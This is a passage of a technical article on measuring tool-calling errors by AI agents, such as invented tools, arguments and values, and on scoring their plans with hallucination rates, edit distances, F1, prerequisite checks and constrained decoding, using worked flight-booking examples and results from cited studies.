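People often use "tool hallucination" for several errors that need different tests. The examples below use the flight task.

| Error | Example | What a program needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | BookTrip | the registry |
| Invented argument | FindFlight with a "cabin_class" | the tool's list of inputs |
| Invented value | CreateTrip with a flight ID that no search returned | the customer's messages and earlier results |
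| Real but wrong tool | FindHotel for a flight request | the flow or the gold plan |

*FARS* (2024), an anonymous conference submission, shows the first two errors in real output. When someone asked for an emergency room in New York, the open model Vicuna-33B called LocalSearch, although the tool's name was Search.Local. When asked to change the volume, it called the right tool but used an "action" argument, although the tool's definition had only "level". The prompt had not listed the available tools, so the model could at best make plausible guesses.

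The first two errors violate the tool's definition, and a program can find them without knowing what the customer wanted. The other two can occur in calls that fit the definition. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes "interface misuse", which violates a tool's input rules, from "semantic misuse", which obeys them but does nothing useful for the task.

A value that neither the customer nor a tool supplied can still be correct, as when an agent fills in ORD for Chicago from memory. An evaluator can count these invented values using only the conversation record, but needs to know the correct values to count wrong ones. A count that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

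FLAP's plans have no arguments, so the only possible errors in a call are an invented tool or a wrong tool. FLAP counts only invented tools as API hallucinations. One of Plan C's six calls, BookTrip, is missing from the registry, so the plan's hallucination rate is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Its second FindFlight call doesn't count because FindFlight is a real tool. Plans A and B score zero, although Plan A leaves out half of what the booking needs.

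To get this result, the extraction program must collect every name used as a call. A program that searches only for known tool names would miss BookTrip, find five valid calls and report no hallucinations. Inconsistent names, such as GetPayInfo and GetPaymentInformation, cause the opposite error, a false report of a hallucination. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance whether near misses count as valid, ideally by checking whether the company's software would accept them.

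There are also three ways to combine results across plans. Pooling the calls in Plans A, B and C gives one invented call in 15, or 6.7%. Averaging the three plans' rates gives 5.6%, because Plan A has only three calls but counts as much as the others. Counting the plans that contain an invented tool gives one in three. Roy and colleagues report the average per plan. For a customer, the share of plans or conversations with at least one invented tool is probably the most informative.

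Some studies instead report a share of errors, which is different from any of these measures. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), invented tools make up 38.48% of the tool-selection errors of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and 4.12% of those of another, ToolACE-8B. These shares alone don't show which model invents tools more often, because a model that makes few errors of any kind could still have a high share of inventions among them.

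Scores also depend on how a company divides its functions into tools. Liu and colleagues rewrote tool definitions without changing the possible actions, for example by merging several tools into one and having the model name the desired function in an argument. If all the travel tools were merged, "BookTrip" would become an invented value in a call to a real tool, and the API hallucination rate would fall to zero even though the model was trying to do the same thing. Fully merging the tools lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points across nine open models. Two closed models from 2026, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points between equivalent sets of definitions. An evaluator comparing two models therefore has to use the same tool definitions for both.

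### How the definition has widened

*Gorilla*, a 2023 project by Shishir Patil and colleagues, gives an early and narrow definition of hallucination. They trained a language model to write calls to machine-learning libraries, then compared the structure of each call with a database of real APIs. If a call matched nothing in the database, they classed it as a hallucination, meaning that the model had made up the tool. They counted incorrect use of a real API as an error instead.

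Later work uses "hallucination" much more broadly. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) include plans that omit a necessary step or put steps in the wrong order. By that definition, all three flawed flight plans contain hallucinations, including Plan B, which calls only real tools. A hallucination rate therefore means little without its definition, and the next three studies each measure something different.

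### When the right tool is missing

Real customers, unlike FLAP's test customers, sometimes ask for things the agent has no tool for, such as a seat upgrade when the agent can only book flights. The agent should then tell them that it can't do what they asked.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 296 tools. For each tool, ChatGPT-4o wrote a request that only that tool could answer, such as one for the current time in a particular village. The researchers then withheld the tool, giving the model no tools in one version of the test and a single irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

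| Model | Version | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | trained on a reasoning model's output | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | standard | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | trained on a reasoning model's output | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
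| Qwen3-32B | thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Every model wrongly called a tool more often when given an irrelevant tool than when given an empty list. This matters in practice because a deployed agent nearly always has some tools. However, the rate in the second column of results combines two errors, misusing the calculator and inventing a weather tool.

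Yin and colleagues conclude that better reasoning goes together with more hallucination. The Qwen3 results are the cleanest comparison because they use the same model with its thinking mode on or off. With no tools available, the effect is small: Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 12 of 296 responses (4.1%) with thinking off and 16 (5.4%) with it on. With an irrelevant tool, the increase was from 107 hallucinated responses to 168, which is hard to dismiss.

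Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model's no-tool hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 41.4% when it could call tools directly, and to 90.2% when it had to write out its reasoning first. They attribute the gap to the reasoning step because the training was otherwise the same. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.28, so it may have learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns a reward. A separate experiment weakens that explanation somewhat, because hallucination also increased when they trained the model only on mathematics problems, without tools.

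These are all open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the best available in late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current commercial agent would perform. A company can easily repeat the test on its own agent by removing one tool from the registry, sending requests that need it, and counting how often the agent replies that it can't help.

### Invented files and invented stations

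*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent trying to fix software problems. It confirmed that 9,595 of the 120,801 calls (7.9%) were hallucinated. At least one hallucinated call appeared in 43.9% of all runs, 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful runs.

Their definition is much wider than FLAP's. A call counts if it assumes anything untrue about the environment, such as a file that doesn't exist or a Python module that isn't installed. Missing files and modules account for more than 85% of the total. In the flight task, most of these would be invented values passed to real tools. The category closest to an invented tool or argument is calls that don't fit the tool's schema. There are 1,220 of these, or about 1% of all calls.

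The 43.9% also does not estimate how often such an agent hallucinates in ordinary use, because the researchers kept at most one failed and one successful run for each software problem, and 81% of the resulting sample were failures. The difference between failed and successful runs does not show that hallucinations cause failure either, because failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful ones 16, which gave failed runs nearly twice as many opportunities to hallucinate. The rates per call are closer, at 8.2% for failed runs and 6.2% for successful ones. The researchers may also have undercounted hallucinations, because they looked for candidates only among calls that produced an error and would have missed any false assumption that did not cause one.

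An error message gives the agent a chance to recover, but a database query with invented values may produce no error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026), a study at Siemens, describes an agent that answered questions about factories. When asked about quality problems at the bonding station, the agent searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The search found nothing, and the agent reported that the station had no quality problems, when it had the most on the line that week.

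Chethan then ran an experiment with 72 routine questions across six simulated industries, using the model Qwen3-32B. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model made one up for 31 of the 72 questions, or 43%. When each tool came with a list of valid identifiers and some context about them, it made up none and answered every question correctly.

The 43% may understate the problem. The results table lists 31 invented identifiers, 27 empty results from valid queries and 14 correct answers, which add up to 72. But according to the text, the invented identifiers caused the 27 empty results, which would leave 27 questions unaccounted for. Either way, only 14 answers were correct. The comparison is also extreme, because the free-text tools didn't give the model the stations' names, so it could only guess unless it asked.

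A flight agent faces the same risk wherever a tool accepts free text. If it looks up a made-up booking reference and finds nothing, it may tell the customer that they have no booking.

### From a rate per call to a rate per conversation

Even a small error rate per call can affect many conversations. If each call independently has a probability *p* of using an invented tool, the probability of at least one such error in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2%, a conversation with seven calls, about the average length of FLAP's gold plans, has a probability of 1 − 0.98<sup>7</sup>, or about 13%, of including at least one invented tool.

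The independence assumption is doubtful. A model that has no suitable tool for a request may invent one, receive an error and invent another. Mistakes also stay in the conversation history, where the model can copy them, as Kimi K2 did with malformed IDs. But a clear error message may prevent the next mistake.

If 1,000 conversations have seven calls each and 2% of the calls are invented, there are 140 invented calls. These affect 140 conversations (14%) if no conversation has more than one, but only 20 (2%) if they always come seven to a conversation. The 13% figure is therefore close to the worst case, and any clustering lowers the true figure.

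Errors in the coding-agent runs are strongly clustered. On average, 7.9% of calls were hallucinated and a run had 27 calls. If hallucinations were independent, about 90% of runs would contain at least one, but Shan and colleagues found them in 43.9%. Differences in run length explain some of that gap. Schema errors cluster even more, with all 1,220 occurring in 101 runs, an average of about 12 each. If they were independent, they would have appeared in roughly a quarter of the 4,398 runs instead of 2.3%.

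An evaluator who has complete conversations should count the affected ones directly instead of using the formula. Clustering also affects what to do next, because errors spread thinly over all conversations suggest a general weakness in the model, while a dozen errors in each of a few conversations suggest a fixable problem with a particular request, tool or prompt.

### What constrained decoding can and cannot prevent

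A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained decoding, in which a separate program checks every possible next token against a set of rules and sets the probability of the forbidden ones to zero before the model chooses.

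Tool names must match an entry in the registry. None of the 13 trip-booking tools begins with B, so a model that has started a call cannot write "BookTrip". Researchers have used this technique for API calls for several years. *Measuring and Mitigating Constraint Violations of In-Context Learning for Utterance-to-API Semantic Parsing* (2023) restricted a model to an API's functions and the arguments that belong to each one. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *FANTAstic SEquences and Where to Find Them*, built a decoder that guarantees calls consistent with the API's documentation.

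Maninger and colleagues generated their constraints automatically from the published specifications of web services. On 395 tasks for Slack, Asana and two Google products, the constraints eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and arguments. They also increased the share of correct calls by an average of 209% when the model wrote the whole call and 143% when it received the address and supplied only the arguments. These relative gains are large partly because unconstrained models got most of the tasks wrong. Giving the models documentation without constraints also reduced illegal calls, but it encouraged them to add arguments that the task didn't need.

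Constrained decoding can ensure that the agent calls a tool that exists, but not that it calls the right one. Suppose it blocks BookTrip in Plan C and the next most likely name is OrderTrip. The plan becomes GetAirports, FindFlight, FindFlight, OrderTrip, Confirm, OrderTrip. Its API hallucination rate drops from 16.7% to zero, but the agent now tries to place an order before the customer has confirmed anything. That order might go through, whereas a call to BookTrip would have produced an error.

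*FARS* shows the size of this gap for an older model, Vicuna-33B, on seven kinds of request, such as playing music or booking a restaurant. Without descriptions of the tools, the model chose the right one 3.0% of the time. Constrained decoding raised this to 93.6%. The other 6.4% of calls went to tools that existed but were wrong for the request, and the model's score for supplying all the expected argument values was 49.1%. Adding descriptions and examples to the prompt raised tool accuracy to 97.3% and the argument score to 59.9%.

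Constraints can even cause wrong calls. The basic decoder in *FARS* forces the model to produce a call from the catalogue every time, so the researchers added a path that lets the model answer in words. Without such a path, a model given one of Yin and colleagues' requests would have to call the irrelevant tool.

Values are harder to constrain than names. A short, fixed list of allowed values works well, as with the factory stations, although a model can still pick S3 when the customer means S4. Chethan expects a plain list would have removed most of the invented identifiers, but didn't test one without the added context. Flight IDs change with every search, so the software would have to rebuild the list from the latest results before each call. A passenger's name or a destination city can be almost anything, so the decoder can enforce only the format.

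## Counting the edits needed to fix a plan

After extracting the calls from a plan, a program can count the changes needed to turn them into the gold plan. Roy and colleagues report this as the number of edits needed to fix the plan, but their definition ignores order. A plan needs no edits if it contains the same calls as the gold plan, even if the agent books the trip before asking the customer to confirm it. Evaluators who want order to count need one of several other formulas, which can rank the same plans differently.

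### Missing and surplus calls

The edit count is the number of missing calls plus the number of surplus calls. If the plan has *p* calls, the gold plan has *g*, and the two have *m* calls in common, then

edit count = (*g* − *m*) + (*p* − *m*) = *p* + *g* − 2*m*

Repeats count separately, so Plan C's second FindFlight is surplus.

| Plan | Missing calls | Surplus calls | Edit count |
|---|---|---|---|
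| A | GetAirports, CreateTrip, GetPayInfo | none | 3 |
| B | none | none | 0 |
| C | CreateTrip, GetPayInfo | FindFlight, BookTrip | 4 |

Plan B gets a perfect score even though it asks for payment details too early. Plan C loses two points over BookTrip, one for the invented call and one for the missing CreateTrip, though a reader might count these as one mistake.

The total doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, so it helps to report the two parts separately. Roy and colleagues publish only totals, but they also give the average length of each model's plans and of the gold plans (6.84 calls). The formula then gives an approximate split. These results are for the harder setting, with all of a domain's flows in the prompt and a thought before each call:

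| Model | Decoding | Calls per plan | Edit count | Missing | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | ordinary | 7.8 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | ordinary | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | FLAP | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| MPT-7B | FLAP | 9.4 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Falcon-40B and Mistral-7B left out about the same number of calls. Falcon-40B has the worse total because it added three unnecessary calls per plan. FLAP's decoding halved the number of calls that Mistral-7B left out, and surplus calls rose slightly. (The FLAP rows use whichever version of the method gave that model the lowest edit count.)

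The split is only approximate because some of the published averages don't fit the formula. Without thoughts, Falcon-7B wrote an average of 56 calls per plan. Cutting those plans to the right length would take at least 49 deletions on average, but the paper reports 40.3 edits. For Koala-13B, the minimum is 39 and the paper reports 31.4. Both models repeated themselves heavily, so the scoring program may have skipped some repeats. It can't have skipped all of them, because no domain has more than 22 tools and the totals would then be much lower.

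Ignoring order can hide many errors. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven models on procedures that require between 2 and 50 calls, using written rules to check each run. Depending on the model, they passed 86% to 98% of the checks on the number of calls to each tool, but only 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence. One missing or misplaced call is enough to fail a sequence check, and in some cases breaking the sequence did little harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, passed 15% of the sequence checks but got 94% of the answers right. However, the tools in that test only do arithmetic. A customer-service agent that makes a booking before asking the customer to confirm it has made an error, even if the booking is correct.

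### Adding order

Sequence edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns a plan into the gold plan, with the same calls in the same order. The best-known version is the Levenshtein distance, introduced in 1965 for error-correcting codes. The allowed changes are deleting a call, inserting one, or replacing one with another, and each counts as 1.

To find the cheapest set of changes, a program works out the distance between ever longer beginnings of the two plans. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* calls of the plan and the first *j* calls of the gold plan. Turning *i* calls into nothing takes *i* deletions, and turning nothing into *j* calls takes *j* insertions, so D(*i*, 0) = *i* and D(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value is the smallest of three options:

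- D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which deletes the plan's latest call
- D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which inserts the gold plan's latest call
- D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *s*, which pairs the two latest calls, where *s* is 0 if they are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other

The Wagner–Fischer algorithm stores these values in a table and fills it in row by row. This is the table for Plan C, with the plan's calls down the side and the gold plan's across the top:

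| | Start | GetAirports | FindFlight | Confirm | CreateTrip | GetPayInfo | OrderTrip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| GetAirports | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| FindFlight | 2 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| FindFlight | 3 | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| BookTrip | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| Confirm | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | **3** | 4 |
| OrderTrip | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | **3** |

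The cell where BookTrip meets CreateTrip holds the smallest of three totals. The cell above it contains 2, and deleting BookTrip adds 1, for a total of 3. The cell to the left also contains 2, so inserting CreateTrip gives 3 as well. The cell diagonally above contains 1, and replacing BookTrip with CreateTrip adds 1, for a total of 2. The cell's value is therefore 2.

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 3. The bold cells show the only path to it that takes just three edits. This path replaces the second FindFlight with Confirm, BookTrip with CreateTrip, and Confirm with GetPayInfo.

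This is an odd repair, because Plan C already asks for confirmation, yet the algorithm changes that call into a request for payment details and changes a flight search into a new Confirm. A person would probably keep Confirm, delete the second FindFlight and BookTrip, and add CreateTrip and GetPayInfo, which takes four changes. The algorithm uses substitution instead because it replaces a surplus call with a missing one in one edit, even if the two are unrelated.

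If Confirm stays where it is, the algorithm can't make the sensible substitution, BookTrip for CreateTrip. Paired calls must be in the same order in both plans, but BookTrip comes before Confirm in Plan C and CreateTrip comes after it in the gold plan. If Plan C had called BookTrip straight after Confirm, substitution would have counted the wrong name as one mistake, which is reasonable.

An evaluator can also forbid substitutions. The three plans then score as follows:

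| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit count, ignoring order | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sequence distance, with substitutions | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sequence distance, without substitutions | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Plan B's two edits are deleting the early GetPayInfo and inserting it after CreateTrip.

For procedures, the sequence distance without substitutions seems the better default because it is easier to interpret alongside the edit count. It is never lower than the edit count, and the difference is always twice the number of correct calls that have to move. Plans A and C have no such calls, and Plan B has one. Allowing substitutions breaks this relationship. Plan C's sequence distance is then lower than its edit count, even though the sequence distance is meant to be the stricter measure.

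### Subsequences, swaps and plan length

Some studies measure what two plans have in common by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest list of calls that appears in both in the same order, possibly with other calls in between. For Plan B, this subsequence has five calls, all but GetPayInfo. If the subsequence has length *L*, the distance without substitutions is *p* + *g* − 2*L*, which is the formula for the edit count with *L* in place of *m*.

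The two approaches differ once an evaluator turns the length into a score. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the length of the longer sequence, and uses the score to test models trained on sequences of tool calls that had already run successfully. On the flight plans, A scores 0.50, B 0.83 and C 0.67. C scores higher than A, although A needs fewer edits. Both plans lack calls, but C has two surplus calls as well as two missing ones, which makes it the same length as the gold plan, so the surplus calls don't lower its score.

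Another option is the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap of two neighbouring calls as one edit instead of two. If an agent asked for confirmation just before searching for flights instead of just after, its score would improve from 2 to 1. Plan B would still score 2 because GetPayInfo has moved past two calls.

Swaps make sense for typing, where people often reverse two letters. In a procedure, the order of two adjacent steps may be the most important thing about them. To cancel a restaurant booking, the agent in FLAP's dataset gets the booking ID, authenticates the customer and then cancels. Swapping the last two calls cancels the booking before the customer is authenticated. Lowering the penalty for every swap would treat this error the same as a harmless swap, such as asking for the diner's city before the time. A better solution is to accept the harmless orders as additional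 gold plans.

A few very long plans can also dominate an average. Plans written without thoughts by SantaCoder, a small model for writing code, needed an average of 25.9 edits, with a standard deviation of 39.8. *GRAFT* (2026) and *CostBench* (2025), two studies of tool planning, divide the Levenshtein distance by the length of the longer sequence, which keeps it between 0 and 1. A six-call gold plan followed by 94 unnecessary calls then scores 0.94 instead of 94.

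Dividing by length also makes a single mistake count more in a shorter plan. In FLAP's dataset, reporting a problem to the bank takes two calls, excluding the opening and closing ones, so omitting one gives a distance of 0.50. Omitting one call from the flight plan gives 0.17. Dividing by length helps when comparing procedures of different lengths, but the difference in scores is hard to justify if both omissions leave the customer's problem unsolved. An evaluator who forbids substitutions should also divide by *p* + *g* instead of the longer length. Without substitutions, two six-call plans with nothing in common are 12 edits apart, so dividing by the longer length would give a distance of 2.

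### F1, links and exact matches

Many studies report F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the plan's calls that belong in the gold plan, *m* ÷ *p*. Recall is the share of the gold plan's calls that the plan contains, *m* ÷ *g*. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2*m* ÷ (*p* + *g*) = 1 − edit count ÷ (*p* + *g*)

F1 is therefore the edit count adjusted for length, and it also ignores order. Plan B gets a perfect 1.00. Plans A and C both get 0.67. Everything in Plan A is in the gold plan, but half the gold plan is missing, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. Plan C's precision and recall are both 67%.

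Some versions also ignore repeats. *GRAFT* compares the set of tools in the plan with the set in the gold plan, so Plan C's second FindFlight isn't penalized and the plan's F1 rises to 0.73. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both versions to score 13 models on 800 financial research tasks.

The results show why an evaluator shouldn't reward short plans without also measuring recall. Qwen-3.5-9B got a perfect efficiency score, which depends on how concise a run is compared with the gold one, but its F1 was only 0.109 because it called very few tools or the wrong ones. Choosing the right tools didn't guarantee correct answers either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1, 0.896, but its final answers averaged just 2.65 out of 5 for correctness.

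The F1 ranking may favor the three models that Cao and colleagues used to make their gold runs. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task, a language model chose the best attempt, and financial experts reviewed it. Those three models then got the three highest F1 scores, though they may well be the best at choosing tools anyway.

F1 can partly account for order if it compares the links between calls as well as the calls themselves. In *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) treat a plan as a graph, with tasks as nodes and dependencies as links. Node F1 is ordinary F1 applied to the tasks, and link F1 applies the same formula to the links. The paper also reports that models invented tasks and links more often with a catalogue of 260 tasks than with one of 23.

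Link F1 depends heavily on what counts as a link. If each call is linked to the next one, the gold plan has five links, and Plan B contains only two of them, GetAirports to FindFlight and Confirm to CreateTrip. Moving one call broke the other three, so Plan B's link F1 is 0.40. If the links are the six data dependencies instead, Plan B satisfies them all and scores 1.00.

*TaskBench* (2023) was an early benchmark for this kind of scoring. Its requests involved AI models, media files and everyday services, and its automatic scores included node and link F1 and a normalized edit distance. The scores' average correlations with human judgements were high, at 0.89 (Kendall's τ) and 0.78 (Spearman's ρ), where 1 means identical rankings. But the requests came without a company procedure, so these correlations are weak evidence of how people would judge a plan that skips a compulsory check.

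Researchers still use these measures. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-Based Agents* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports node and link F1 on TaskBench's data, extended with plans that have loops and merging branches. Links can describe a plan in which two branches run in parallel and then join, whereas a sequence has to put one branch first even if the order makes no difference.

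The strictest score is exact match, which is 1 if a plan is identical to the gold plan and 0 otherwise. *GRAFT* also reports exact match, and JourneyBench's score is all or nothing as well. The table compares these scores on the three flight plans. Higher is better in every row.

| Score | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, counting repeats | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| F1, ignoring repeats | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
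| Link F1, consecutive calls | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Common subsequence ÷ longer plan | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Correct calls before the first mistake | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan B ranks first or ties for first on every measure. The order of A and C depends on the measure, but this hardly matters to the customer because neither plan can book a flight. Both reach OrderTrip without a trip or payment details. The main argument for exact matching is that partial credit can make a useless plan look partly correct.

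An exact match scores Plan B, which can book the flight, the same as the two plans that can't, and it doesn't show a developer what to fix. *GRAFT* also counts the correct calls before the first mistake. This count shows where a plan first goes wrong but doesn't measure anything after that point, so a plan that left out only GetAirports, the first call, would score zero.

### More than one valid plan

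All these comparisons assume that the gold plan is the only correct one. If other plans are also correct, the comparisons penalize agents for using them. *ALRM* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken-style instructions, gives the example of moving several objects into a basket, which can be done in any order.

One of the 12 valid plans for booking a restaurant in FLAP's dataset reverses the order of the gold plan's first three questions and swaps the last two. It is just as good, but its Levenshtein distance from the gold plan is 4. If substitutions aren't allowed, the distance is 6, twice Plan A's score.

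The solution is to calculate the distance to every valid plan and keep the smallest. The restaurant plan is one of the valid plans, so its distance becomes zero. Plan B's distance is 2 only because of the company's rules. If only the data dependencies mattered, Plan B would be one of 15 valid orders and its distance would be zero.

An evaluator using this method should calculate all of a plan's scores against a single valid reference plan. Otherwise, a results table could combine the recall from one comparison with the edit distance from another. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, chooses one reference for each test case and uses it for every metric. It selects the reference with the highest F1, breaking ties by recall and then by the arrangement of the calls.

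If the procedure has branches, the list should include only plans for the branch that applies to the test case. Otherwise, an agent that took the wrong branch would not be penalized for it.

*ALRM* instead uses a language model to read the instruction, the gold sequence and the robot's sequence, and give a score of 0, 1 or 2. This is useful when nobody can list all the valid sequences. However, the model may score inconsistently or overlook a missing step, while a program that works from a list gives the same score every time.

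### Wrong arguments

In a real conversation, an agent can also call the right tool with the wrong arguments, for example by searching for flights from Austin when the customer said Boston. Elkoussy and Perez treat correcting the arguments as a substitution with a weight of 0.5, while inserting a tool, deleting one, or replacing one with another has a weight of 1.

In the paper's example, the gold sequence is tool_a with *x* = 1, then tool_b with *y* = 2. The agent calls tool_a with *x* = 9, then an unnecessary tool_c, then tool_b correctly. Correcting the argument adds 0.5 to the distance and deleting tool_c adds 1, for a total of 1.5.

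Counting wrong arguments as half an edit is reasonable for showing that the agent was nearly right, but it can greatly understate the harm to a customer. Calling OrderTrip with the wrong trip ID buys someone the wrong ticket, yet it adds half as much to the score as an unnecessary airport lookup. An evaluator can increase the weight for correcting OrderTrip's arguments, but raising it above 2 has no further effect, because the algorithm will instead delete the call and insert the correct one for a total of 2. A higher penalty therefore also requires larger weights for deleting and inserting that call.

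Counting edits also requires a rule for which arguments count as wrong. *AuditKIT* can require arguments to match the reference exactly, allow extra arguments as long as all those in the reference are present, or compare names only.

Under the more lenient rule, the score can depend on how a program pairs calls. Suppose the reference has two flight searches, one from Boston on any date and one from Boston on 3 May, and the agent makes both, starting with the dated one. A program that takes the first acceptable match pairs the dated search with the undated reference. The agent's undated search then can't match the reference that requires a date, so a correct run loses a point. *AuditKIT* avoids this by finding the pairing that matches the most calls overall.

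### Edit distance as a training reward

Elkoussy and Perez also used their distance, *d*, to train a model, with *e*<sup>−*d*</sup> as the reward. A perfect sequence earns 1, one edit reduces the reward to 0.37, and the example above, with a distance of 1.5, earns 0.22. A model that gets nearly everything wrong at first still receives some credit for getting closer, which it would not if only correct answers were rewarded.

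The distance made up a quarter of the total reward, the final answer another quarter, and following the written rules the remaining half. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 tasks that took three to eight calls each. The model's average distance reward rose from 0.301 to 0.782. If every run had been equally far from its gold sequence, that would mean a drop from about 1.2 edits to 0.25. The share of correct answers rose from 4.8% to 67.5% on new tasks of the kinds used in training, and from 7.7% to 46.2% on two kinds of task not used in training.

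These are large improvements, but the model trained on all three rewards at once, so the results don't show how much the distance contributed. Performance also fell on one kind of task, a set of nested loops, where the number of correct answers out of seven dropped from six to one.

The formula suits short procedures better than long ones. Going from two edits to one raises the reward by 0.23, but going from ten to eight raises it by about 0.0003, which gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Dividing the distance by the sequence length before applying the formula would help. Including every valid plan also matters more in training, since a model rewarded for matching a single gold sequence may learn to treat its order as mandatory even where the company doesn't require it.

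### When one missing call matters more than another

The most serious objection to edit scores is that they treat all calls as equally important. In FLAP's car-rental flow, finding a promotional offer and adding it to the trip takes two calls, so a plan that skips this step needs two edits. A plan that cancels a ride without authenticating the customer needs only one, so it scores better even though its mistake is more serious.

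The usual solution is to give each call a weight. If a missing Authenticate has a weight of 10 and the other calls have a weight of 1 each, the unauthenticated cancellation scores 10 and the forgotten offer 2. This works well with the edit count, but substitutions can bypass the weights in the sequence distance. Suppose the agent asks for the customer's city when it should have authenticated them. If every substitution has a weight of 1, the algorithm replaces the question with Authenticate and adds 1 to the distance instead of 10. The evaluator has to forbid substitutions or give those involving Authenticate an equally high weight.

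Weights also need a justification. Elkoussy and Perez use them in their separate score for following rules, where getting the whole sequence right counts for 4, calling each tool the right number of times for 3, and getting every argument exactly right for 1. They gave exact arguments a low weight so that one early arithmetic error wouldn't ruin the whole score, and they acknowledge that the weights strongly affect the results. That reasoning suits their arithmetic tasks, but a company would have to base its weights on how much each mistake harms its customers, and two managers could easily disagree about whether a skipped identity check is ten or a thousand times as bad as a forgotten offer.

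An average can hide a serious error even if the error has a large weight. If 5 out of 1,000 cancellations skip authentication, a weight of 10 adds only 0.05 to the average score, less than if one agent in ten made a single unnecessary lookup. For the few calls that must never be missing, a company can avoid this by reporting how many plans omit them.

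## Counting calls made before their prerequisites

An edit score measures how far a plan is from the gold plan, but not whether the agent made each call after its prerequisites. A prerequisite check tests this directly and requires only a dependency graph, not a gold plan. A program goes through the calls in order, keeps a list of those already made, and flags any call with a prerequisite that isn't on the list. It adds flagged calls to the list too, so they can satisfy the prerequisites of later calls.

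The score is the number of flagged calls divided by the number of calls in the plan, so lower is better.

Using the API graph, the program flags Plan A's first call, FindFlight, because its prerequisite, GetAirports, isn't on the list. Confirm has no prerequisites, so it passes. OrderTrip needs Confirm, CreateTrip and GetPayInfo, but only Confirm is on the list, so the program flags it. Plan A therefore scores 2 out of 3, or 67%. In Plan B, every call comes after its prerequisites, so the score is zero. In Plan C, the program flags only OrderTrip, for the same reason as in Plan A.

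The flow graph connects steps, not calls, so the program relies on the evaluator's assignment of two calls to each of the three steps. The evaluator also has to decide whether a step counts as done when the agent has made any of the step's calls or only when it has made all of them.

| Graph | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| API graph | FindFlight, OrderTrip (67%) | none (0%) | OrderTrip (17%) |
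| Flow graph, any call completes a step | none (0%) | GetPayInfo (17%) | none (0%) |
| Flow graph, all calls needed | Confirm, OrderTrip (67%) | GetPayInfo (17%) | OrderTrip (17%) |

If any single call is enough to complete a step, Plan A follows the flow perfectly, because it makes a call in all three steps in the right order. This rule works well alongside the API graph, which already catches the calls missing inside each step. The rule is riskier if a step contains a check whose result no later tool uses, such as authentication. If the agent skips the check but makes another call in the same step, neither graph will show the omission.

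An evaluator can also add the flow's two arrows to the API graph and run a single check. Plan A scores 67%, and Plans B and C score 17% each. Separate scores are more useful to whoever has to fix the agent, because the combined score doesn't show that Plan B breaks a company rule while Plan C is missing data.

### When the prerequisite never comes

A prerequisite can be late or absent, and Plan A's score depends almost entirely on how the evaluator treats absent ones. These are three reasonable rules, all applied to the API graph:

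| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a late or absent prerequisite ÷ all calls | 2/3 (67%) | 0/6 (0%) | 1/6 (17%) |
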